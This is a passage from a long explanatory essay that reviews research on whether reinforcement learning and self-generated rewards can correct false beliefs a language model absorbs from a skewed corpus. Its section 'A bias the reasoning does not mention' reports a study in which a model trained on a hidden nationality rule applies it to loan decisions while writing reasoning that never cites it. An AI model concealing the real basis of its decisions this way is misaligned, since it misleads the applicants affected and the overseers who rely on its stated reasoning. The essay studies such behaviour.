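### Which pattern from pretraining wins

One difference is that real training may favour some correct answers over others. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, trained models from scratch on known mixtures of mathematical text. The mixtures included up to three collections of worked solutions, each in a recognizable format. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 used different styles of code, and the third used prose. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to grade-school word problems and tracked which format the models used.

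During the first pass through the problems, the models settled almost entirely on one format, usually the most accurate one. Their accuracy also rose most during this pass. For example, one model with 150 million parameters initially wrote 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, but it ended up using TinyGSM, which was more accurate.

Zhao and colleagues then doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 text in pretraining. The new model's initial solutions were split between formats in a similar way, and those in the TinyGSM format were still more accurate. But this time reinforcement learning converged on the OpenMathInstruct1 format, and the final accuracy was lower.

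The formula doesn't predict such a collapse, because it multiplies the probability of every correct output by the same amount and so preserves their proportions. Sampling probably explains it. A format that gets slightly ahead appears more often, so it gets rewarded more often and moves further ahead. With a stronger penalty, the model still wrote some solutions in prose, and its accuracy was about the same.

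These patterns are ways of writing a solution, so the experiment doesn't test beliefs directly. But it shows that rewarding only correct answers can strengthen a less accurate pattern, and that the amount of training text containing a pattern can affect the outcome.

### Many attempts at the same problem

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined whether training lets models solve problems they couldn't solve before. It used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. When k is 1, pass@k measures how reliable the model is, and when k is large, it gives some idea of what the model can do at all.

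The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

For example, suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves one of them 50% of the time and the other 2% of the time, so it averages 26% on a single attempt. After training, it solves the first 95% of the time and never solves the second, which raises its average to 47.5%. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

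A model given many attempts might also reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the chains of thought for the hardest grade-school problems that each model solved. The base model had at least one valid chain for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Lucky guesses therefore don't explain the base model's results on those problems. Programming tests are very hard to pass by luck, and the base models overtook the trained ones there too.

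The team concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce but doesn't add new kinds of reasoning. Imitating a stronger model's solutions did extend the range of problems a model could solve. The formula can explain why reinforcement learning might fail to add solutions, but not why the trained models fell behind, because no problem becomes harder under the ideal policy.

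### Limits on response length

The limit on response length affects this comparison. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, compared the reasoning model DeepScaleR with the model its reinforcement learning started from. That starting model had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1, so it was not strictly a base model. Both models attempted the same 1,000 problems under three length limits, and any response that reached the limit before giving an answer counted as wrong.

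| Longest response allowed | Starting model's responses cut off | DeepScaleR's responses cut off | Does the starting model overtake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 30.6% | 12.2% | No |
| 16,000 tokens | 15.5% | 1.9% | Apparently, but chance could explain it |
| 32,000 tokens | 5.6% | 0.4% | Yes |

The starting model wrote longer responses, so a tight token limit lowered its scores more and hid the crossing. A limit can also distort the result in the starting model's favor. On programming problems with a limit of 2,000 tokens, the trained models hit the limit more often than the starting model and scored lower at every number of attempts.

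Yang also argues that researchers had been too quick to accept crossings visible on a graph. Establishing a crossing requires good evidence both that the trained model is ahead at some number of attempts and that it is behind at some larger number. Of nine public models tested with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens, including four that Yue's team had studied, only one met this standard, and it no longer did after a correction for the number of comparisons.

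Failing the test is weak evidence that no crossing exists, because a thousand problems are often too few to detect one. For one of the nine models, the test had only a 21% chance of detecting a loss of the estimated size.

A cleaner comparison used 1,060 new competition problems and a 32,000-token limit. Two 1.5-billion-parameter models, DeepScaleR and ProRL, fell behind their starting model when allowed many attempts. DeepScaleR was 7.6 percentage points ahead on a single attempt but 2.0 points behind after 128. Two 7-billion-parameter models showed no clear loss. Reinforcement learning can therefore leave a model slightly behind its starting model over many attempts, but this does not happen in general.

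### Locked onto a wrong answer

The few problems that caused the crossing are the closest evidence in this dispute on whether training removes false beliefs. DeepScaleR and ProRL each lost 33 of the 1,060 problems, which the starting model solved at least once in 128 attempts and the trained model never solved. Each also solved about a dozen that the starting model had not. Most hard problems that remained solvable became easier.

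Training could improve a model's results on one problem and worsen them on another that was equally hard at first. The starting model solved each of two problems from the AIME 2024 competition in 14 of 128 attempts. The trained model, ProRL, solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all.

Yang found that on a typical lost problem, more than half of the models' answers were the same wrong answer, compared with about a third on similarly hard problems that they could still solve. In half the cases, that wrong answer was already the starting model's most common one. The models did not run out of space or produce nonsense on the lost problems.

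ProRL was also hard to steer away from these answers. Yang gave it the opening of a correct solution to each of nine lost problems and let it continue. It reached the correct answer 2.3% of the time when given the first 2,048 tokens, and 17.2% of the time when given the first 4,096, which in many cases was nearly the whole solution.

Solving one of the lost problems requires recognizing that certain regions overlap. The trained model identified the overlap in its chain of thought, but then wrote that its initial calculation might be correct after all. In 125 of 128 attempts, it gave the answer that results from ignoring the overlap. Similarly, the model with the implanted belief about cakes recalled the usual oven temperature and still chose the false one.

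Yang's explanation is that training can sharpen a model's probabilities, much as a low temperature does. This makes the correct answer more likely when the wrong answers are scattered, but less likely when a single wrong answer dominates. A large enough reward could outweigh the harm, but only if the model produces the correct answer often enough to receive it.

Reinforcement learning may therefore have the same weakness as a vote among sources. DeepScaleR had not been trained on the lost problems, so no reward had counted against its wrong answers to them. Rewards on checked problems had improved the model on most of the unchecked ones but made some of its errors there more persistent.

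This evidence is limited because the errors were mistakes in mathematical reasoning, which may not behave like false claims learned from text. The errors also affected only about 3% of the problems, and the models were small by current standards.

Public models differ in many ways besides reinforcement learning, so Yang also trained five versions of one small model, four with reinforcement learning and one to imitate reference solutions. Reinforcement learning reduced the average number of different answers to a problem from 18 to about 4, while imitation reduced it to about 9. On 3,000 new problems with 4,096 attempts each, the four reinforcement-learning versions solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than the original model, and the imitation version solved 24 more. Only one of the four crossings met the strict standard, so the loss from reinforcement learning is less certain than the gain from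 imitation.

### Problems that become solvable

A model can become able to solve some new problems even as the total number it can solve falls. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked the problems that a 7-billion-parameter base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems.

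They blame the losses on training that continues after it stops helping. Suppose a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts. If its true success rate is about one in eight, it would almost certainly solve the problem at least once in 256 attempts, so further training can hardly improve pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts. But it can still narrow the range of answers the model gives. On two harder benchmarks, continuing from the fifth pass through the training problems to the twentieth raised average single-attempt accuracy only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

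Chen and colleagues then trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, which raised pass@256 above the base model's level on the harder benchmarks. The model could learn without a correct answer to reward because they scored each wrong answer as −1 instead of comparing it with the group's average. Training therefore made those wrong answers less likely and left more probability for other answers.

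A penalty of this kind might dislodge a false belief before the model has produced the true one, but it wouldn't show the model which alternative to adopt. Penalizing "Sydney" as Australia's capital would make "Melbourne" more likely as well as "Canberra", and the model would need some other reason to prefer "Canberra".

The full method, which trains mostly on problems with few or no successes, matched or slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on three benchmarks. On AIME 2025 the score rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, but that test has only 30 problems, so the gain is three problems.

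Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, report larger gains from a curriculum, which adjusts the difficulty of the training problems as a model improves. In each of three rounds, they picked problems at the edge of what the model could solve, trained it to imitate a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then used reinforcement learning on a wider set. Before the curriculum, the five starting models had 538 cases in total where a model failed to solve a test problem in 256 attempts. After it, the models solved 226 of these. That would leave 312 unsolved cases, but there were 350, so the models must have failed on 38 that they had solved before.

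Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points, while the curriculum raised it by 9.8. The curriculum used only a few of the teacher's solutions, but they brought in reasoning from outside the model, so we can't attribute all of the gain to reinforcement learning.

A model can also fail 256 times in a row on a problem it is able to solve. If its chance of success is 0.3% per attempt, this will happen 46% of the time. The original model might therefore have solved some of the problems that seem to become solvable after reinforcement learning if it had been given another 256 attempts.

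### Combining simple skills

Reinforcement learning can also make a difficult task possible without ever rewarding the model for completing it. Suppose a task has five steps, and a model gets each step right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, it completes the task with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%, and will probably fail all 128 times in 128 attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 70%, the probability of completing the task rises to 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

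Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, using four artificial systems of algebra, one based on a Rubik's cube. They trained models only on single operations and tested them on chains of two to five. Of the chains that a model had never solved in 128 attempts, 22.6% reached a success rate of at least one in eight after training. The average success rate on the chains that reached this threshold was about 60%.

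Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition, since the original models may already have had a small chance of success. In practice, the difference between 0.2% and 17% is large. Rewards for single steps also improved performance on longer chains that never earned a reward, so treating each question separately underestimates how much training can improve skills.

The same arithmetic gives less reason to expect reinforcement learning to correct false beliefs. In a five-step argument, a model might get four steps right 99% of the time, while the fifth depends on a fact that the corpus misreports and the model recalls correctly only 1% of the time. The whole argument would then succeed about 1% of the time, however reliable the other steps became. More reliable reasoning would help if it let the model derive the fact another way or notice a contradiction, but the experiment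 tested neither.

Training also damaged some skills. Wang and colleagues found that Llama and Gemma models often got worse at single operations they had previously done well, while Qwen models lost much less. They suggest that training for the highest average reward can sacrifice some skills to improve others.

### Chess moves that few people play

Chess is closer to the problem of a skewed corpus. A record of human games contains mistakes as well as good moves, and a correct move that few players find will be rare in it. A chess engine can check the moves independently.

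In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on human games and then on example puzzle solutions, in which the model wrote out possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on puzzles, rewarding the models only if every move in the solution was correct. The test puzzles used different board positions from the training data, so any improvement had to carry over to positions on which the models had never been rewarded.

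On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves the model already preferred. On harder puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three. But it also more often strengthened a wrong move the model already preferred, leaving the correct move outside the top three.

When the correct move replaces a wrong move the model had favoured, the change looks much like giving up a false belief. This change also occurred on unchecked positions, an effect the Sydney example could not show. Other wrong moves became more strongly favoured, similar to what happened with the locked mathematics problems, so the same training can correct some of a model's errors and entrench others.

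The correct moves were more within reach than the researchers' phrase "nearly absent" may suggest. A move with a probability of 4% has a 28% chance of appearing at least once in eight attempts, so training would often have a chance to reward such moves. The model also may not play a move that ranks in its top three. The comparison starts from the model already trained on puzzle solutions, so it doesn't measure the whole change from the base model.

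The results also do not show what the model had come to believe. Its preference for a move may reflect a habit rather than a belief about the position. None of these studies ran a more direct experiment, which would be to implant a false belief in a model, reward it for correct answers on related questions, and test whether the belief disappeared.

### What pretraining has to supply

How much a model gains from reinforcement learning depends heavily on what it learned before. Shen and colleagues varied the size of their chess models and the number of games they learned from, then compared the models after equal amounts of reinforcement learning. Models that had predicted human moves better in pretraining solved more of the puzzles, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.93 to 0.99. Models that had seen more games also improved faster during reinforcement learning. A billion-parameter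 language model trained on mathematical text showed a similar pattern.

Predicting human moves, including mistakes, prepared a model to play better than the humans in its corpus, perhaps because predicting even a poor player's moves requires knowing a good deal about chess. The scaling experiments varied how much of the record the models learned from, not how misleading it was, so they don't show that more text from a skewed source would help correct the skew.

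The benefit also depends on whether the model's earlier training suits the task. In Ni and colleagues' tests, reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score by 31.2 percentage points on a mathematics benchmark but only 5.2 on questions about drugs. A Llama model of similar size gained 1.4 points on the mathematics benchmark and 16.7 on the drug questions.

The researchers investigated the cause by training small models from scratch on puzzles about rearranging and replacing letters. In one version, most of the pretraining examples needed one or two steps, and the researchers varied how many needed three. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the less familiar kind of puzzle only if pretraining had overlapped enough with it. More overlap led to larger gains until the model was already doing well.

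General-purpose language models seem to have the same problem in chess. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) reports that Qwen and Llama models trained by reinforcement learning on chess puzzles stopped improving at a low level. The researchers also tried having the models imitate 1,000 chains of thought from OpenAI's o3 before reinforcement learning. The models' reasoning became more thorough, but their puzzle scores levelled off in much the same way, and Llama's got worse. The researchers suspect that the models lacked knowledge of chess rather than the ability to reason.

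Cai and colleagues' curriculum, by contrast, used 20 worked solutions per round, and its models improved greatly. Those models had probably been trained on a lot of mathematics already, so a few examples may have been enough to help them use it. Like the chess learners, a model trained on a corpus that leaves out most of a subject would have learned little that rewards for correct answers could build on.

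## What if the judge learned from the same corpus?

A chess engine can reward a good move that few people play. Many questions on which a corpus might mislead a model have no such check, such as why a war began or whether a policy worked. Developers can instead base the reward on people's ratings, a second model, or agreement among the model's own answers. Yang and colleagues note that learned judges apply criteria derived from human judgements, so their scores remain a proxy for what developers want.

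People are imperfect judges too. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that training on human feedback can make models more convincing without making them more accurate. Raters who have read the same pages as the model may also share its mistakes.

### Rewarding the most common answer

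Suppose 60% of a model's answers to a question share one error and the other 40% are right. If the most common answer earns a reward of 1, the reward goes to the error. Under the formula for the best policy, with β at 0.1, the odds of the right answer become

(0.4/0.6) × exp(−1/0.1) ≈ 0.00003

or about 3 chances in 100,000. If the right answer had led by 60% to 40%, the same rule would have left the error with 3 chances in 100,000.

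Average accuracy can rise even as the model gets worse on some questions. Suppose the right answer leads by 60% to 40% on seven of ten questions and trails by the same margin on the other three. Training raises the model's average accuracy from 54% to 70%, but leaves it with almost no chance of ever answering those three correctly.

Collecting more votes makes the majority more likely to be wrong on those three questions. If each answer is right 40% of the time and there is only one alternative, the right answer wins the vote 32% of the time with five answers, 15% with 25 and about 2% with 101. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove the general result in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. Extra votes reduce random sampling error, but they can't correct a majority that is wrong in the long run. Without outside supervision, the model generally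 can't identify such cases, because a large wrong majority looks exactly like a large correct one.

A panel of raters does less harm if each rater's verdict counts separately. If 60% of raters share the error, the wrong answer gets an average reward of 0.6 and the right answer gets 0.4. The odds of the right answer then fall by a factor of exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7, so its probability drops from 40% to 8%. The right answer is still common enough for a later check to find and reward it.

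### Training on the model's own votes

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the majority rule in *TTRL*. For each test question, their model wrote 64 answers, and they treated the most common one as correct. They then used reinforcement learning to reward answers that matched it. The model was never given the correct answers, although it trained on the test questions themselves.

The gains in mathematics were large. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the AIME 2024 competition and from 46.7% to 83.4% on the 500 problems in MATH-500. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 29.1% to 27.7%, while the five other models in the main comparison gained 1.2 to 4.9 points.

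The method worked on AIME even though the vote picked the right answer only 37% of the time at the start of training. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to how widely the wrong answers were scattered. The most common answer made up only 16.6% of the total, so most wrong answers didn't match the voted answer and correctly received no reward. At that stage, 92% of the individual rewards were correct.

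This protection disappears when the wrong answers are the same. In the example with a 60% error, every wrong answer gets a reward of 1 and every right answer gets 0, so every reward is wrong. Mathematics may be a favourable subject because a number can be wrong in so many ways. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a small Qwen model's frequent answers on MATH-500 were mostly right and its rare ones mostly wrong, with the misleading cases in between. A corpus that repeats one false claim would put that claim among the frequent answers.

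Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, later tracked what happened to each problem as three models went through the same kind of training. The models could already solve 44.5% of the problems reliably. They learned to solve only 0.7%, and they got worse at 21.6%. On MATH-500, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters got worse at 53.8% of the problems while its average score rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Qwen3-4B, which could already solve most of its problems reliably, got worse at only 0.8%.

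The right answer won about 58% of the early votes on the problems that the Llama model eventually got wrong. By the last third of training it almost never won. This is worse than the simple arithmetic predicts, since an answer that starts ahead should stay ahead. Perhaps rewarding wrong answers to some problems changed the weights in ways that affected answers to other problems. Lin and colleagues reduced the losses by weakening the reward while a vote was unstable and keeping some reward for minority answers. These measures delay the point at which a wrong answer takes over, but they don't show the model which answer is right.

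*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) tested more directly whether the wrong votes cause the damage. With voted keys, performance rose and then collapsed, and the keys became steadily less accurate before the collapse. Training remained stable when the researchers removed the wrong keys, which they could identify only because they had the true answers.

### Rewards that contain no information

Some models improve even when the reward is unrelated to the truth. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a large set of mathematics problems with five different rewards, then tested it on MATH-500.

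| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A common wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (a coin flip) | 21.4 |
| Putting some answer in a box | 13.8 |

For the third reward, they picked problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong and rewarded that answer. The model might well have become more likely to make those errors, but the test used other problems, where a general improvement in how it solved problems could still raise the score.

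One such habit was writing solutions as computer code, without running it. The model did this in 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% afterwards. Before training, its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. If those rates had stayed fixed, using code in every answer would have added only 11.5 points, so this habit can explain at most about half of the gain from random rewards.

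A random reward can strengthen a habit because the training method limits how far one update can change a token's probability, in proportion to its current value. This limit is meant to keep training stable. If it is 20%, a token at 2% can rise only to about 2.4%, while a token at 90% can rise to 100%. Shao and colleagues conclude that the limit favours what the model already did often.

Other researchers dispute the explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, could reproduce the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. The Qwen model's pretraining data had probably included the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore used newly generated arithmetic problems, on which only correct rewards gave steady gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) replies that contamination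 can't be the full explanation. According to the review, it found that stronger models outside the Qwen family can gain too. The review considers the question open.

On each of these accounts, the improvement came from something the model had acquired before the random rewards began, since random rewards can't teach any mathematics. The gains therefore depended heavily on the base model. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random or wrong rewards, and some got worse. Shao and colleagues also found that the majority-vote method often failed outside the Qwen family, although Zuo and colleagues had reported a gain of 15 points on MATH-500 for a Llama model. Differences in set-up may explain the disagreement.

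### Labels that fit together

A model can also judge a whole set of answers by how well they fit one another. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, gave a base model a list of claims and searched for the set of "true" and "false" labels with the highest value of

score = α × (sum of log P(each label | all the other labels)) − (number of contradictions)

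The first term is high when the model can predict each label from the others, which suggests that they all follow one rule. The second term counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one sum that are both labeled "true", to prevent trivial solutions like calling everything true. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms. The search starts from about eight random labels, adds or revises one at a time, and usually keeps a change only if the score rises. The researchers then train the model on the labels it produced.

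On TruthfulQA, the collection of popular misconceptions, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on its own labels did as well as one trained on the correct labels. The same base model often did no better than guessing when prompted directly. This is some of the best evidence that a model can tell truth from common misconceptions without being given the correct labels.

It is limited, though, because the corpus contains both the misconceptions and many corrections of them, and the model only needs to recognize which statements belong together. TruthfulQA had also been public for years before Llama 3, so the model may have seen some of its answers. An 8-billion-parameter version did moderately worse than its counterpart trained on correct labels.

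Wen and colleagues also built a test that the method was bound to fail. They defined a good poem as one that mentioned the sun, and asked the model which of two poems was better. Its labels were no better than chance, because mentioning the sun had no bearing on how the model judged poems. The method can find only a rule that is already natural to the model.

That rule isn't necessarily truth. Canavan and colleagues tested a range of such methods on public statements that fact-checkers had rated, chosen so that the speakers' political leaning had no correlation with accuracy. When the prompt asked which statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched political leaning better than they matched the facts. The only exceptions were combinations of many separate classifiers. The model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama that did not reason in writing, so a stronger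 system might do better. Still, the labels were orderly and predictable, and without the fact-checkers' ratings nobody would have noticed that they followed political leaning more than accuracy.

In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) explain the improvement theoretically as a search for coherence that extracts supervision from the model's pretraining prior. They prove a worst-case accuracy guarantee that is strongest when the prior is closest to the process that generated the data. But the theorem defines accuracy as agreement with that process. If the process is a skewed corpus, the guarantee is only about agreement with the corpus, and the old objection that a coherent system could be a coherent fiction still applies.

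### A bias the reasoning does not mention

If a judge is biased, we might hope to notice by reading the reasoning of the model it trains. *Do models say what they learn?*, a preliminary study, tested this with invented loan applications. The prompt told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to act as a loan officer, assess whether each applicant was likely to repay, explain its reasoning and recommend approval or rejection. Training rewarded recommendations that followed a hidden rule to approve every Canadian and reject every American.

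After training, the model's recommendations followed the rule in about 99.5% of 2,000 new cases. It never gave nationality as a reason, though it mentioned the applicant's nationality in 43.9% of its responses, usually just to repeat the details of the application. That was barely more than the 42.8% before training.

The researchers gave the model two applications that differed only in nationality. Each applicant spent $1,090 a year more than they earned. The model described this as a minor concern outweighed by stable employment when the applicant was Canadian, but it described a relatively high risk of default when the applicant was American.

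These arguments influenced the model's recommendations. The researchers took reasoning that did not mention nationality, changed the nationality in the application, and had the model finish its answer from the original reasoning. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, so the bias had mostly acted by changing which arguments the model wrote.

This was one small model learning a very simple rule, and its earlier training may have discouraged it from citing nationality. It was more open about some other criteria, such as whether an applicant's income exceeded their expenses. But anyone reading a single response would have found an ordinary argument about money. Detecting the bias requires deliberately comparing responses to similar applicants.

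### Rewriting the corpus

A more ambitious idea is to have a model correct the text itself. In June 2025, Elon Musk wrote on X that his company xAI would use its Grok models to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and then retrain on the result.

xAI released Grok 4 the following month, and in October 2025 it launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Grok writes. It does not appear to have published a comparison between a model trained on a rewritten corpus and one trained on the original, so the effect on accuracy is unknown.

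Qiu and colleagues suggest a similar research direction, in which a large reasoning model could think at length about everything in its pretraining data and look for the beliefs that best explain all of it. They compare this to how Einstein arrived at special relativity by noticing that the fixed speed of light conflicted with accepted ideas about motion.

Such a project could do some good, because a model can state conclusions that follow from facts in separate documents, as in the experiment by Abreu and colleagues, and can mark passages that contradict each other. But to delete an error, it has to decide which of two conflicting passages is wrong, using judgement it learned from the same corpus. It can add missing information only if that information follows from the rest of the corpus or comes from an outside source.

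Rewriting can also destroy evidence. Suppose 60% of the pages that name Australia's capital name Sydney and 40% name Canberra. A model that always writes its most probable answer would change every page to Sydney. The next model's training data would then contain no disagreement about the capital, and so no sign that Sydney might be wrong.

The same result comes more slowly if each model generates text at a temperature of 0.5 and the next model trains on that text. Each round squares the odds, so Sydney's share rises from 60% to 69%, then 84%, then 96%.

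At a temperature of 1, the expected share stays at 60%, but some rare claims disappear by chance. A fact that appears in one page per thousand has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of a thousand new pages. If it is absent, a later model can't learn it from those pages. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) reports this kind of loss in successive models trained on one another's output, with the rarest material disappearing first.

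In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Learners*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) proved a theorem about a chain of learners who share a prior and each learn from the previous learner's output. If each learner picks a hypothesis at random in proportion to its posterior probability, the learners' hypotheses eventually reflect the shared prior, whatever data the first learner saw.

Developers can prevent much of this loss by keeping the original text. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that models did not collapse when each generation trained on the original data together with all the synthetic data generated so far. This preserves the minority of pages that say Canberra, but it also preserves the original skew.

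### When a related judge can still help

A judge trained on the same corpus as the model can still be useful, because judging an answer can be easier than producing one. For example, it is hard to find two numbers that multiply to give 8,633 but easy to confirm that 89 and 97 do, so a judge can correctly reward that answer without having known the factors.

Qiu and colleagues asked GPT-5 for honest solutions to hard mathematics problems and for wrong but convincing ones, then had a model with only 0.6 billion parameters judge them. The judge preferred the deceptive solutions when it scored each one separately, but the honest ones scored higher when the researchers measured how much each solution helped the judge predict solutions to related problems. Each false argument was plausible on its own, but together they fitted badly. A false account that people had made consistent across many documents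 would be harder to catch this way.

Judging has less of an advantage on questions of fact. A rater who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will mark "Canberra" wrong, however careful the model's explanation is, unless the rater looks it up.

Diversity among raters helps if their errors have different causes. This might be true of raters from several countries who learned different accounts of the same war.

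Partial checks may be the most practical remedy, but they don't work automatically. If a reliable check replaces the majority vote one in every ten times the model attempts a question, a popular error still gets an average reward of 0.9, and the truth gets 0.1. The check would have to count more than nine times as much as a vote before training favoured the truth. Developers could instead use checks to find where the votes go wrong and discard those votes, as *When Self-Belief Misleads* did.

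Checks developed on easy questions sometimes work on hard ones. Canavan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's internal representations of statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to distinguish safe computer commands from malicious ones. It ranked a safe example above a malicious one 87% of the time. No other method exceeded 75% when nearly all its training examples were safe. But with the smaller Llama model, the classifier ranked the safe example higher only 67% of the time, and on the political statements the same approach also followed political leaning more than fact.

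If reliable rewards drive improvement, models should improve fastest where answers are easy to check. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) do see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Rapid progress in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that the same models have corrected what they learned from their corpus about history or politics.

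## Have models reasoned past what their texts said?

We need to know what a model's corpus contained to tell whether the model has reasoned past it, and developers of commercial models rarely publish theirs. Mossel argues in *The Refutability Gap* that nobody can verify that a model's finding is new if its training data are closed and unsearchable. Historical models, which learn only from text written before a chosen date, offer a way around this problem. Later discoveries show where the old texts were wrong, and the model should not have read about those discoveries.

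### The relativity test

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed the best-known test of this kind. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes it as testing whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. The corpus would be skewed in a known direction, because nearly every page about gravity would treat Newton's law as exact.

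The same corpus would also contain a clue. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, explains that Newton's law had one known failure at the time. Mercury's orbit slowly rotates, and about 43 arcseconds of this rotation per century had no explanation (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Astronomers blamed an undiscovered planet, which they named Vulcan. General relativity needs no such planet, because it predicts that each orbit turns by an extra

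6πGM / [c²a(1 − e²)]

radians. Here G is the gravitational constant, M is the Sun's mass, c is the speed of light, a is half the length of the orbit and e measures how far the orbit departs from a circle. For Mercury this comes to 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, which gives 43 arcseconds. A model that arrived at the theory could therefore check it against measurements in its own corpus. Those measurements would be an independent check, because Mercury's motion did not depend on what physicists believed.

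The choice of 1911 affects what the test measures. In 1907 Einstein realized that a person falling from a roof would feel no gravity. He put the underlying principle, that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, into a review article he was finishing that year. A 1911 corpus that included German physics journals would therefore contain the starting point of general relativity, and the model would only have to develop the theory from there. To test whether a model could find that starting point itself, researchers would need a corpus that stopped before 1907.

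### Models trained on old text

Michael Hla tried a smaller version of the experiment. He trained a 3.3-billion-parameter model on text from before 1900 and showed it observations from experiments that later overturned classical physics. One was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Making the light brighter releases more electrons but doesn't give each one more energy, while raising its frequency does.

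Einstein explained this in 1905 by proposing that light delivers its energy in packets. A packet of frequency f carries energy hf, where h is Planck's constant, so an electron that needs energy W to escape the metal leaves with at most

hf − W

For potassium, W is about 2.3 electronvolts. A packet of violet light carries about 3.1, which leaves up to 0.8 for the electron. A packet of red light carries about 1.8, so red light releases no electrons however bright it is.

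Hla's model sometimes suggested that light carries energy in definite amounts, but it usually failed to reach the modern explanation. Its partial success is hard to credit to the model alone, because whoever writes such a prompt knows the answer and can pick the observations that lead to it. Physicists in 1900 had to work out for themselves which of many puzzling results mattered.

Talkie, which Levine and colleagues introduced in April 2026, is a larger model, with 13 billion parameters. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents. They also trained a second model of the same design on modern web pages. Talkie did about as well as the second model on core tests of language and numeracy, but worse on tests of knowledge. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap on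 the knowledge tests.

Levine and colleagues also tested whether models trained on old text could learn to program. They gave the models examples of Python functions and allowed 100 attempts at each new problem. The models solved only problems that needed a single line or a small change to an example. In one case, Talkie was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing the plus sign to a minus sign. The decoder goes beyond anything in Talkie's corpus but doesn't contradict anything there, so this result doesn't test whether reasoning can correct what a model learned from its corpus.

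Keeping later knowledge out has proved difficult. An earlier version of Talkie with 7 billion parameters named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed some of his New Deal laws. The larger version has also produced some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts can get in through misdated documents, or through modern introductions and footnotes in old books. Even a tiny leak could spoil the relativity test. If one token in a million came from after the cutoff, Talkie's training data would include 260,000 modern tokens, or about 195,000 words, which is longer than most popular books on relativity.

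Recent AI systems are better than older software at reading scanned pages, but Levine and colleagues found that these systems tend to insert modern facts. Older software makes so many mistakes that, with the same amount of computing, a model trained on its output reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%.

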